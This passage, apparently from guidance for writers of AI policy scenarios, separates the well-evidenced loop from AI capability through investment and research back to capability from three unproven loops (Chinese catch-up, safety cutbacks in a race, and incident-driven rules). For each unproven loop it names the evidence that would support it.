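| Rules → slower AI | Days or weeks | Supported for brief delays only |

The loop from AI capability through investment and research back to capability is the only one with enough evidence behind it to assume in every scenario, and only for the world as a whole. Whether it lengthens the American lead should vary between scenarios. Writers can also assume that, for the rest of the decade, export controls will leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have, while its own chip industry grows.

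The other three loops are hypotheses, because each has at least one link that nobody has shown to work. A scenario that depends on one of them should identify the unproven link and the evidence that would support it. For the catch-up loop, that evidence would be a frontier model trained on Chinese chips, followed by new American controls that officials justified by pointing to the model. For the safety loop, it would be a developer that cut its tests after learning that a foreign rival had cut its own. For the incident loop, it would be a binding law that cited a particular incident and delayed a model by more than a few weeks.
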